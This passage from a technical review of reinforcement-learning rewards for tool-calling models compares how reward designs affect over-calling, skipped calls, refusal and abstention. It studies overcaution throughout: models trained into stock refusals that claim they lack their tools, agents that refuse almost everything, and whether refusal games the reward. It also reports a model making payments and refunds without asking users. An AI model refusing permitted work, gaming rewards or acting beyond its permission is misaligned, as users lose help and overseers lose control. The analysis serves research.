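| Answers, with a bonus for useful calls | 2.70 | 1.39 | 85.9 | 73.1 |
| Answers, with both charge and bonus | 1.78 | 1.22 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
| The same, divided by one standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 62.8 | 64.5 |

Rewarding only right answers cut calls by a third while accuracy rose. The number of useful calls stayed the same, so nearly all the dropped calls were useless. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a model learning to skip useless calls. But the remaining calls were still poor. When the team stopped this model at its first call, it was 1.1 points less accurate if shown the crop it had asked for than if made to answer immediately.

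A call counts as useless here if it doesn't help that model at that moment, so a crop that contains the answer can still be useless if the model can't read it properly. The reward with both a penalty and a bonus produced almost four times as many useful calls as the answer-only reward, from about the same total number of calls. The answer-only reward had therefore left a good deal of skill undeveloped, much as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

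### A charge for calls that went too far

The last row of the table shows a real fault. The model made fewer than one call per question, and its accuracy on V\* fell 9 points below its starting level.

The penalty is 0.05 for each call that fails the tests or belongs to a wrong answer. This is small compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can greatly magnify the penalty's effect. Suppose four attempts at a hard question all fail, after three, two, one and no calls. Their rewards are −0.15, −0.10, −0.05 and 0, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GRPO would reinforce the failed attempt that made no calls more strongly than it reinforces each right answer in a group that is half right and half wrong, where the advantage is +1.

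The full method divides only the reward for the answer by its standard deviation. It leaves the penalties unscaled and ignores them if every attempt fails. Peng and colleagues point out that the two runs also differ in the divisor's minimum value, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the division.

The penalty on calls probably caused the model to skip them, but this wasn't reward hacking, because skipping calls didn't increase its reward. If every call incurred the penalty and none earned a bonus, the model trained on answers alone would score about 0.71 per V\* question (0.801 minus 1.84 penalties of 0.05), while the model that stopped making calls would score about 0.59. Training pushed the behavior past the point where it increased reward, as it did with the search agents described earlier that almost always refused.

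### Skipped calls that training leaves alone

A model can also keep skipping calls because the reward doesn't correct it. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each reply into its tool calls and the written answer that follows, and computes a separate advantage for each part. Errors in the calls then affect only the calls' advantage, and a well-written answer can't make up for a bad call.

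The split creates a gap, because a reply with no call has no call section to penalise. The team therefore added a safeguard. If a request needs a call and the reply contains none, the reward for the written answer becomes −0.5, whatever its quality. An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct removed parts of this design. All figures are percentages, and "own test" is a set of 4,000 held-out requests from the same source as the training data:

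| Training | Replies with no call at the end of training | Success on own test | BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.4 | 79.1 | 69.8 |
| Written answers learn only from the safeguard | 0.5 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| Written answers learn from no reward, including the safeguard | 14.2 | 67.5 | 61.5 |

The 14.2% probably reflects skipping that was present at the start of training and that persisted without the safeguard. In one representative run of the full method, between 10% and 15% of attempts contained no call at the beginning, and the rate approached zero by the fiftieth update.

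This happens because the formula compares each attempt's calls only with those of other attempts that made calls. The resulting advantages average zero, and a reply without a call gets no advantage. Training therefore teaches the model to prefer good calls to bad ones but doesn't, on average, favour calling over not calling.

The skipped calls were a fault. The share of replies with no call was 13.7 percentage points higher than in the run that kept the safeguard. If the skipped calls would have succeeded as often as the others, and the model skipped calls as often on the test as in training, skipping would account for about 10.8 points of the 11.2-point drop in the success rate.

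Zhan and colleagues removed the reward for good written answers and the safeguard together, so this ablation can't show whether the model would game the reward. Testing that would require a run that keeps the reward for written answers and removes only the safeguard, so that a fluent reply with no call could earn credit.

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem. Its models read images and can search the web, run Python or zoom in. They used a tool in about 27% of attempts at the start of GRPO training, and the rate stayed between 20% and 35% throughout. About a quarter of the examples in their earlier supervised training contained a call, so the models seem to have kept the rate they learned from imitation.

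The team argues that GRPO trains tool calls too little. Among questions where at least one attempt used a tool, every attempt that used one failed on about 40%. Attempts without tools all failed on about 25% of questions. When all the tool-using attempts at a question fail, they get a negative advantage if a direct answer succeeded, and zero advantage if every attempt failed.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between calling and answering directly, because a smaller group of attempts is more likely to fail completely even if each attempt is just as likely to succeed. With eight attempts per question, only about two would use a tool and the other six would answer directly. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the two tool-using attempts would both fail 25% of the time, but the six direct answers would all fail less than 2% of the time.

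Better calls could still improve results. The team's method takes attempts whose calls failed, keeps the reasoning before the call, and resamples the call and everything after it. For the 8B model, this beat ordinary GRPO by 1.8 points on average over nine benchmarks. It also beat GRPO with twice as many attempts by 1.1 points, though it used only a quarter more attempts than ordinary GRPO. So the low rate of tool use was partly a fault, because training missed calls worth learning, but GRPO didn't lower the rate.

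### Refusal with no reward at all

A very high rejection rate can come from supervised training alone. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without reinforcement learning on about 21,000 examples from their own simulated office assistant and public tool-calling datasets.

On the office tasks, the fine-tuned model succeeded more than 99% of the time. On BFCL, it answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, whereas the original model had called one for all 400. In 255 of those replies, it wrote that it did not have access to the tool it had been given. Its accuracy on non-live calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its irrelevance detection rose from 88.8% to 95.8%.

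The cause was about 780 examples in one public dataset that contained stock refusals, such as saying that the assistant's abilities are limited to the tools listed. The small model gave these refusals in far too many situations. If the team had used reinforcement learning and reported only the rejection score, a reader might have credited the reward with teaching restraint or blamed it for encouraging refusals.

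The paper's counts of replies without a call make it possible to calculate $d'$, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. The requests that need a call below are the 2,111 in five BFCL categories, and the others are the 1,124 irrelevance items:

| Training data | Called when a call was needed (%) | Called when no tool fitted (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.4 | 17.6 | 3.1 |
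| Unfiltered | 54.9 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Filtered to remove stock refusals | 98.5 | 25.6 | 2.8 |
| Filtered, with examples of tools that nearly fit | 99.1 | 19.9 | 3.2 |

The unfiltered data made the model cautious and also much worse at distinguishing requests that need a call from those that don't. Three of the four models made a call for nearly every request that needed one, so a handful of replies can change their $d'$ by 0.1 or 0.2, but the drop to 1.4 is far larger.

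Filtering out the refusals fixed the skipped calls but caused some over-calling, because it also removed examples of justified rejection and left only public examples that contained a call. The same filtered data had a much worse effect on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose irrelevance detection fell from 81.2% to 35.4%.

For the last row, Kovalenko and Redchych replaced 1,500 public examples with requests that the available tools couldn't fulfill, even though the tools were on the right topic. This brought rejection back to about the original level on non-live requests without reducing calls. But in a simulated online shop, the model made 64 payments, cancellations and refunds without asking the user over 547 tasks, up from 24.

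The paper also gives an extreme case of the flaw described earlier, in which BFCL counts unreadable output as a rejection. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4-mini scored 100% on irrelevance detection because none of its replies contained a readable call. When the team also accepted calls in other formats, the score fell to 87.5%, and they found that the model had attempted a call on 60% to 68% of the requests that needed one.

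### What leads a model to call too often?

Training a model to reason can increase over-calling even if the training involves no tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports experiments by Yin and colleagues on SimpleToolHalluBench, where each request comes with either no tools or only an unsuitable one. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models invent or misuse tools more often, and these errors increased as the reward rose. This happened even when the models were trained only on GSM8K maths problems.

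Ravikumar's explanation is that a reward for right answers gives no credit for admitting that no answer is possible, so a model learns to always produce something, even when it should decline a request. Kirichenko and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared two pairs of models with and without reasoning training, and found that the training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

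But the reward can't be the whole cause, because Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they only changed the prompt to make a model reason. The models trained on maths also weren't exploiting a reward for calls, since their training included no tool calls. The link between higher reward and more tool errors is a correlation.

The benchmark also has no requests that need a call, so it can't show whether the models became worse at judging when to call or just more likely to call. Yin and colleagues reduced the errors by training on pairs of better and worse replies, but only by making the models less useful, which suggests that the training mostly made them call less.

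Kovalenko and Redchych produced a similar shift in the other direction. They continued training their filtered model on pairs in which a call was right and a stock refusal was wrong. With these pairs alone, which included no cases where refusing was right, irrelevance detection fell to 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for a control that had the same amount of further training without them.

Zhan and colleagues also trained models with their own version of ToolPO, an earlier method. A language model judged whether each attempt had solved the task, and the calls earned separate credit. As described, this credit is the number of correct calls divided by the number of reference calls, so an unnecessary call doesn't lower it and might raise it by matching a reference call.

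Under this reward, Qwen3-8B went from 1.7 calls per task to 4.0, while the references contained about 2. Its success rate on the team's strict call-matching test fell from 69% after supervised training to 32%. The extra calls did less harm in conversations with simulated customers, where it succeeded on 44.3% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for ordinary GRPO. A scorer that requires particular calls may count some harmless exploration as failure.

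The same reward affected two Qwen2.5 models differently. The 7B model began to open calls without closing them, and its readable calls fell from 1.9 per task to 0.7. The 3B model kept its format, and the judge's score rose from 0.24 to 0.50 while strict success fell from 65% to 51%. Replacing the judge with a program that checked the calls against the reference raised the 7B model's success from 20% to 77%, so the judge's reward caused that failure. The paper reports no such run for the 8B model, so the cause of its extra calls is less certain.

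**Bonuses for useful calls.** In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a bonus without a penalty produced 2.70 calls per question, compared with 1.84 when the reward depended only on the answer. Nearly half of the calls made with the bonus failed the tests of usefulness. Li and colleagues gave a bonus for calls that reduced uncertainty, which roughly doubled the number of calls compared with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy rose in both cases, though the extra calls used more resources. A bonus becomes a problem if the model can get it for calls that don't improve the answer.

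A reward for the answer reinforces every call in a successful attempt, including unnecessary ones. Before reinforcement learning, only 12.8% of the calls that Peng and colleagues' model made in successful attempts on V\* were both needed and used, compared with 11.8% of all its calls. The reward therefore barely favored useful calls over useless ones.

This helps explain why one model in the first experiment increased its tool use to 75% of questions. It was equally accurate with and without tools, but the reward did not discourage the calls. If the resources used by calls matter, that model was over-calling, as the other two had been.

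### Does any model refuse in order to earn more?

The opposite results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish answering directly from admitting that the model can't help. A reward for right answers is the same whether the answer came from memory or from a search, so training favours whichever is more often right, and a model that uses tools badly learns to call them less. Admitting that no tool fits earns nothing, so training discourages it. A model can therefore learn both to skip searches it doesn't need and to invent an answer, or a tool, when it should decline.

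The starting model determines which of these tendencies GRPO can strengthen. GRPO has few rejections to reinforce if the model rarely declines, and few useful calls to reinforce if the model rarely makes them. The training mix also matters, because a model can't learn when to decline from requests that all need a call.

None of these experiments shows a tool-calling model refusing requests it could have handled because refusal earned it a higher reward. The incentive can exist on paper, as the break-even calculation showed, but the closest results all fall short of demonstrating it:

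| Experiment | What happened | Why it doesn't show refusal for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 14.2% of replies had no call | The models already skipped about that often |
| Peng and colleagues | Calls fell below one per question | The model answered instead of refusing, and would have earned more by calling |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | 374 of 400 simple requests got no call | The training used no reward |
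| Qian and colleagues (ToolRL) | Rejection scores varied widely between rewards | Single runs, with no test of whether rejecting raised the reward |

The best causal evidence comes from factual questions rather than tool calls. In the experiments by Che and colleagues described earlier, models learned to refuse easy questions that they still answered correctly when forced to answer. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented this.

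The same design would work for tools. A trainer could train two copies of one model, changing only the reward for rejection, and then force a call wherever a model declined a request that needed one. If the forced calls were mostly right, and the model had earned more reward overall by declining, it would have been gaming the reward. If the calls were mostly wrong, the model's low confidence in them would have been justified.

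## Which rewards improve both rejection and call accuracy?

The strongest evidence is for TRUST, a reward that scores the decision whether to call separately from the rest of the reply. It made a 4B model less likely to call without justification and less likely to answer directly when it shouldn't. R2IF raised both call accuracy and rejection accuracy on three of four models, although training with a plain binary reward gave about the same rejection accuracy on BFCL. Rewards for saying "I don't know" mostly produce far fewer wrong answers but also lose some right ones. Penalizing calls can remove unnecessary ones, but a penalty on every call also makes the model skip calls that would have helped.

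### R2IF: a binary gate with softer terms

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, add up three scores:

$$R = 3R_{\text{binary}} + R_{\text{cer}} + R_{\text{smv}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 if the format is right and the calls match the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. If no tool fits, the model has to write a fixed sentence, "None of function can be used", where a call would go. This sentence gives the model a way to decline, which Tool-N1's reward lacked. It also prevents a garbled call from counting as a rejection, which could happen under EGPO's reward.

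The softer terms score the reasoning. For $R_{\text{cer}}$, a second model reads the reasoning and tries five times to finish the call. The score is that model's success rate minus its usual success rate without the reasoning. $R_{\text{smv}}$ checks whether the reasoning explains each argument, for example that "San Francisco" needs "CA" added because the tool requires "City, State". It gives credit only for calls that are exactly right. If no tool fits, it compares the reasoning with a prepared explanation of why none does.

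On a request that needs one call, a wrong call earns at most 1 and a right call earns at least 2, so good reasoning can't make a wrong call score higher than a right one. But when every call in a group is wrong, GRPO still reinforces the one with the most helpful reasoning.

The team trained four models on 2,500 ToolACE examples, about a fifth of which needed no call. These are the BFCL results, in percent:

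| Model | Reward | Non-live calls | Live calls | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None (untrained) | 30.8 | 37.1 | 78.6 |
| | Binary | 33.3 | 38.4 | 98.5 |
| | ToolRL | 31.2 | 35.8 | 95.2 |
| | R2IF | 29.4 | 37.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (untrained) | 30.5 | 35.1 | 92.4 |
| | Binary | 31.7 | 39.9 | 98.6 |
| | ToolRL | 28.0 | 27.7 | 98.6 |
| | R2IF | 31.8 | 43.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (untrained) | 55.5 | 56.1 | 87.9 |
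| | Binary | 55.1 | 60.0 | 96.9 |
| | ToolRL | 57.5 | 61.6 | 95.6 |
| | R2IF | 59.5 | 63.3 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (untrained) | 40.5 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| | Binary | 65.4 | 37.1 | 90.3 |
| | ToolRL | 68.1 | 45.0 | 85.7 |
| | R2IF | 69.4 | 56.2 | 91.0 |

The paper's overall score is the unweighted average of these three columns, so rejections make up a third of it. For the smallest model, the overall score rose from 48.8% to 54.4%, and the whole gain came from rejections.

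Llama's results are the best evidence of better discrimination. Even if every non-live request it failed after R2IF training was a skipped call, it would have called a tool on 69% of the requests that needed a call and 9% of the requests that no tool fitted, for a $d'$ of 1.85. Before training, it called a tool on 46% of the requests that no tool fitted, so to reach the same $d'$ it would have had to call one on 96% of the requests that needed a call.

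The two small Qwen models probably skip many calls they should make. They reject almost everything they should, but get only 29% to 43% of calls right. The same two models got about 80% of non-live calls right when Qian and colleagues trained them with ToolRL's reward, though with different prompts and training data. Cheng and colleagues also tried both models, untrained, as the second model for $R_{\text{cer}}$. Both often gave the rejection sentence even when the request needed a call, and each succeeded on fewer than 1% of such requests.

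R2IF made the 7B model better at calls than the binary reward did, but 3 points worse at rejections. Removing $R_{\text{smv}}$ raised that model's rejection accuracy from 93.6% to 95.9% and lowered its live accuracy from 63.3% to 59.9%, so this term seems to favour calling. On Llama, removing it made all three scores worse.

On ACEBench, R2IF matched or beat the binary reward on both call and rejection accuracy for all four models. The rejection scores differ in steps of two points, which suggests that the rejection test has about 50 items.

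A warm start may explain much of R2IF's lead. Its models first learned from worked examples, while the paper describes only GRPO training for the binary and ToolRL baselines. Without the warm start, R2IF's overall BFCL score on Llama was 66.0%, compared with 66.3% for ToolRL's reward and 64.3% for the binary reward. On the 7B model, it was 68.9%, below both baselines.

R2IF also needs a language model to write notes on every argument in the training data. Scoring with the second model lengthened each training step by 3% to 11%. On Llama, the reasoning was 163 tokens long with R2IF's reward, compared with 92 with ToolRL's.

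### TRUST: a separate score for the decision

Zhou and colleagues built TRUST around the four options in When2Call. The reward for one decision is

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{ans}} + c\,R_{\text{cls}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format and $R_{\text{ans}}$ scores agreement with the reference reply. $R_{\text{cls}}$ scores only the choice of option. The right choice earns 3 points. Confusing a call with a direct answer earns 2, and so does confusing a question to the user with an admission that the model can't help. Any other mistake earns 1.

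The weight $c$ depends on perplexity, a measure of how unsure the model is of the words it writes. $c$ is 0.5 if the model's right and wrong decisions on a request have the same average perplexity, 0.88 if the average for the wrong decisions is 0.2 higher, and 0.12 if it is 0.2 lower.

The paper has two error rates. Tool hallucination covers unsupported calls, and the false direct answer rate covers unwarranted direct answers. Neither includes cases where the model should have called a tool but instead refused or asked a needless question. Those cases affect only the accuracy.

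The difference matters for SAGE, a method that adds no training and asks the user when it is unsure. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it had no tool hallucinations and only 8.9% false direct answers, but its accuracy was 73.4%, well below TRUST's 80.8%. These are the results of training the same model on When2Call, in percent:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tool hallucination | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
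| None (untrained) | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| Without the weight $c$ | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| Without $R_{\text{ans}}$ | 79.0 | 38.4 | 2.6 |
| Without $R_{\text{fmt}}$ | 75.9 | 24.0 | 1.9 |

TRUST lowered both error rates and raised accuracy by 11 points, which changing the threshold alone is unlikely to do. Removing $c$ gives the GRPO-trained model described earlier, which mostly replaced unsupported calls with false direct answers.

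The version without $c$ still scores the decision at full weight, so the drop from 80.8% to 72.5% measures the effect of $c$. Because the paper has no run without the decision score, we can't tell from these results how much scoring the decision separately helps.

Results on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, support the same interpretation. Without $c$, the model's score on requests with insufficient information rose from 90.8% to 96.0%, but its overall score fell from 52.9% to 39.4%. With TRUST, the two scores rose to 94.4% and 56.4%. On BFCL, TRUST raised irrelevance detection from 79.2% to 84.8% and live accuracy from 71.1% to 84.1%, but multi-turn accuracy fell from 52.0% to 49.6%.

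It's less clear why $c$ helps. Zhou and colleagues say it pushes wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty. But the formula as printed gives every rollout in a group the same $c$, so it can't reward an unsure mistake more than a confident one in the same group. Under GRPO, $c$ can only change how much the decision counts relative to the format and the reply. Since $c$ is always below 1, the decision counts for less, especially where the model is confidently wrong. The paper reports one result per setting, so some of the difference may be chance.

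TRUST kept the model's uncertainty informative. Before training, the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5%. After training, the overlap was 70.2% without $c$ and 35.3% with TRUST. An application that withholds doubtful calls would need this overlap to be low.

The team also used TRUST on whole conversations, adding it to a checklist-based reward at one or two important turns. Compared with the checklist reward alone, this raised an 8B model's BFCL irrelevance detection from 71.5% to 79.3% and its non-live accuracy from 80.1% to 82.3%. On When2Call, it cut tool hallucination from 75.4% to 49.9%, which is still very high. This version needed a 235B model to label the turns and a 30B model to judge decisions during training.

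### Paying for "I don't know"

Research on factual questions has more thoroughly tested rewards for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else with a three-level reward that gives 0 for abstaining. If a group of sampled responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives no signal because all the responses score −1, while the three-level reward reinforces abstaining.

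These are the averages over four sets of questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt, in percent:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-level | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | Three-level | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

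Compared with the binary reward, the three-level reward reduced Llama's right answers by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 28.9 points. About a fifth of Llama's extra abstentions therefore replaced right answers, whereas over half would have done so if it had abstained at random. The model could evidently distinguish doubtful answers from others. But the results don't show that the reward taught it to do this, because they would look the same if the model already had this ability and the reward only raised the confidence it needed to answer.

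With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, GRPO discourages abstaining only if right answers outnumber wrong ones in the group, because the group's average reward is positive only in that case. Wei and colleagues oversimplify when they say that abstaining is at a disadvantage in any group that also contains a right answer. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average is negative, so GRPO reinforces the abstention.

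**TIAR.** An obvious refinement is to pay more for abstaining on hard questions. *TIAR* derives a reward of $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. Under GRPO, this also changes the advantages of the right answers. Take a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, so that $\hat{p}$ is 1/6 and abstaining earns 0.67:

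| Reward for abstaining | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 0.67 | +1.54 | −0.77 | +1.15 |
| 0, with the bonus added afterwards (TIAR) | +2.12 | −0.71 | +1.37 |

The higher reward raises the group's average and, in this case, its standard deviation, so the one right answer loses over a quarter of its advantage on a question where right answers are rare. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, while the F1 score for abstaining (which combines how often the model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified) rose only from 72.45% to 72.60%.

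TIAR first computes the usual advantages, then adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to those of abstentions only. This leaves the right answer's advantage unchanged, but its probability can still fall, because making abstentions more likely leaves less probability for everything else.

TIAR's measured benefit is close to zero. It beat the three-level reward on abstention F1 in 17 of 31 datasets and on accuracy in 11 of 24, with one training run for each method. The three-level baseline averages 67.07% accuracy in one of the paper's comparisons and 72.7% in another, a much larger gap than the 0.76 points attributed to the distortion. The arithmetic is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish how much the distortion matters in practice or that TIAR improves discrimination.

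**AWA-RL.** *To Answer or to Abstain* sets the refusal reward before training, question by question. It first estimates the chance $p$ that an ordinary search agent gets the question right. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal

$$r_{\text{ref}} = 1 - p^{\gamma} - \text{penalty}$$

The "courage" factor $\gamma$ sets how readily the model should answer. Ignoring the penalty, when $\gamma$ is 1, answering has a higher expected reward than not answering if the chance of success is above 50%. When $\gamma$ is 0.2, this threshold falls to about 25%.

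The penalty discourages excessive refusal. If the model refuses more often than the estimates predict, every refusal earns less, down to −1 when it refuses everything. If it refuses less often than predicted, each refusal earns more. For example, if $p$ is 0.3 for every question and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the expected refusal rate is 21% and a refusal earns 0.21. If the model refuses 60% of the time, a refusal earns −0.38, which is worse than a wrong answer.

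The brake prevented the collapse into near-total refusal that a fixed reward of 0.05 caused in agents trained from scratch. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B after a warm start on search examples, averaged over three sets of questions, in percent:

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.25 | 50.9 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
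| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 21.0 | 30.6 |

With the adaptive reward at $\gamma = 0.25$, the agent gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with a fixed reward of 0.2, so it was slightly better at choosing which questions to refuse. At higher refusal rates, the agent gave more right answers with the adaptive reward but also more wrong ones, which looks like a different threshold for refusing. Most of the other differences in the table also look like threshold changes.

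Too high a refusal reward can also make agents worse at answering. Agents trained from scratch with $\gamma$ at 1 got only 47.5% of their attempted answers right, compared with 50.0% for agents that hardly ever refused. The agents with $\gamma$ at 1 refused 36% of questions, which should have made them more accurate on the rest.

Changing the data instead of the reward gave erratic results. When unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training set, agents trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while those with a warm start refused under 2%. AWA-RL avoids this erratic behavior, but it requires an extra pass over the training data to estimate $p$, as well as tuning $\gamma$.

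### Do these rewards carry over to tool calls?

TruthRL applies only partly to tool calling, because declining is the correct response when no tool fits a request and can earn the full reward. In TruthRL's setting, every question has an answer, so abstaining is never correct and the trainer has to choose how much to reward it.

This also limits the problem that TIAR identifies. A tool-calling request either needs a call or doesn't, so if the reward follows those labels, no group contains both a correct call and a correct rejection. The distortion appears only if the trainer also rewards the model for declining requests that need a call, because it might get the call wrong. On BFCL, those rejections would count as skipped calls.

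AWA-RL's agents do use a tool, but they refuse after searching, so their refusals give little evidence about whether they should have searched. The brake on refusals could be more useful, because a trainer with labelled requests knows exactly what share need no call and could lower the reward for declining whenever the model declines a larger share than that. None of these papers tests this.

Giving a model a tool can make it less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adding search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. A model that learned to abstain without tools might therefore need more training once it has them.

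### Charging for calls

A charge for calls is meant to stop over-calling, but it can make skipping profitable wherever a direct answer sometimes works. One safeguard is a free allowance. *Synthesize and Reward* adds the following term to its graded reward, for a reply with $n$ calls when the reference has $n_{\text{ref}}$:

$$-\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

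A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. A model that makes only the required calls is never penalized, so the budget doesn't encourage it to skip any. Removing this adaptive budget lowered scores by about 9 points in total across three benchmarks. The paper's main results cover multi-step tasks, and none measures rejection separately, although 8% of the training examples need no call.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, compare each reply with the most economical right reply in its group. Their models check scientific claims against tables and charts, and can use tools to read them. The trainer multiplies the reward for the answer and format by a coefficient that depends on $m$, the number of calls:

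| Fewest calls in any right reply | No calls | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |

Giving zero reward to replies that skip the tool call does very little to discourage skipping. If every correct reply used a tool, any reply without one was wrong and would otherwise have earned at most 0.1 for its format.

The first row carries more risk. Each claim is either supported or refuted, so a guess is right about half the time. With four direct guesses in a group, there is a 94% chance that at least one is right. The formula then treats tools as unnecessary and slightly reduces the reward for correct replies that used them. GRPO can magnify this small reduction. If all four replies in a group are right and two of them used one call, those two get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

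Even so, the coefficient helped Qwen3.5-4B. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on the other. If the model had skipped many calls it needed, accuracy would have fallen. But replies also became half as long. They had averaged 2,760 tokens, with a training limit of 4,096, so some of the gain may come from fewer unfinished replies. ToolSciVer doesn't report which claims lost their calls, so it's unclear whether the model became better at judging when to call a tool or just had a higher threshold for calling one.

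### Fewer calls at the same accuracy

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, do give that breakdown. Their method, RA-GRPO, trains a model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. It compares the cost of calls only among right answers, so a cheap wrong answer gains nothing:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\frac{\bar{C} - C_i}{4}$$

$C_i$ is the cost of a correct attempt, and $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the correct attempts in its group. Dividing by four, the maximum number of calls, instead of by the standard deviation keeps small differences in cost small.

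A call adds to the penalty if the reasoning after it hardly depended on the cropped image it returned. The trainer measures this dependence by replacing the crop with random ones and computing how much less likely the same reasoning becomes. On questions that the original model could reliably solve without tools, every call adds an extra penalty.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method cut calls by 12%, from 1.13 to 0.99 per question, while average accuracy on seven benchmarks barely changed (68.0% and 68.1%). Zhao and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the original model did better with or without tools. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then calls per question:

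| Training | Tool not needed | Tool helps | Tool harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 95.3 / 1.10 | 75.9 / 1.14 | 47.6 / 1.35 |
| RA-GRPO | 95.1 / 0.97 | 77.2 / 1.00 | 61.5 / 1.01 |
| Every call counts as wasted | 95.2 / 0.27 | 70.7 / 0.74 | 66.9 / 0.64 |

RA-GRPO reduced repeated calls but did not make the model better at deciding whether to call a tool. The model still made about one call per question, whether or not a tool was useful. The team acknowledges that a drop in repeated calls doesn't show that the model can judge when a tool is needed. The accuracy gain on questions where tools help is also tiny. The reported percentages fit a set of 307 questions, which would make the gain four questions.

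In the run in the last row, the trainer treated every call as wasted, and the model made far fewer calls. It still called tools almost three times as often on questions where they helped as on questions where it didn't need them. (Calls on questions that didn't need tools still carried an extra penalty, which may explain part of the difference.) But the model also skipped useful calls. Accuracy on questions where tools help was 5 points (16 questions) lower than with ordinary GRPO, and average benchmark accuracy fell to 66.5%. Because the runs differ only in how they penalize calls, this is good evidence that a penalty can make a model skip calls it needs.

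Rewarding tool calls shifts the threshold the other way, toward more calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool much more often, both on questions it failed without the tool and on questions it could already answer.

*ToolVision* (2026) gives a bonus only on questions where tools measurably helped the model before reinforcement learning. On those questions, a right answer with a successful call earns an extra 0.5 if the benefit was strong and 0.2 if it was weak. The first six calls carry no penalty, and each later call subtracts 0.05. Unlike a flat bonus, this gives the model a reason to call tools only on the questions where they had helped.

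## Do the gains carry over to other model sizes and families?

Reinforcement learning improved nearly every tool-calling model tested, including Llama models, though some gains were close to zero. The ranking of binary and graded rewards is much less consistent. Four teams compared ToolRL's graded reward with a binary one, on five models in total. The graded reward did better in every comparison on two of the models, but on the other three, the better reward varied with the study or the benchmark.

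### Do larger models gain more?

Zhang and colleagues used their binary reward to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest improved only a little on BFCL's calls, much less than the larger ones. The 7B model's average rose from 77.0% to 84.8%, and the 14B model reached 86.0%.

Qian and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their graded reward. They also fine-tuned each model on the same 4,000 examples for comparison. These are the BFCL results, in percent, where "calls" means the non-live, syntax-checked requests:

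| Model | Overall, untrained | Overall, SFT | Overall, GRPO | Calls, SFT | Calls, GRPO | Rejections, SFT | Rejections, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 59.9 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
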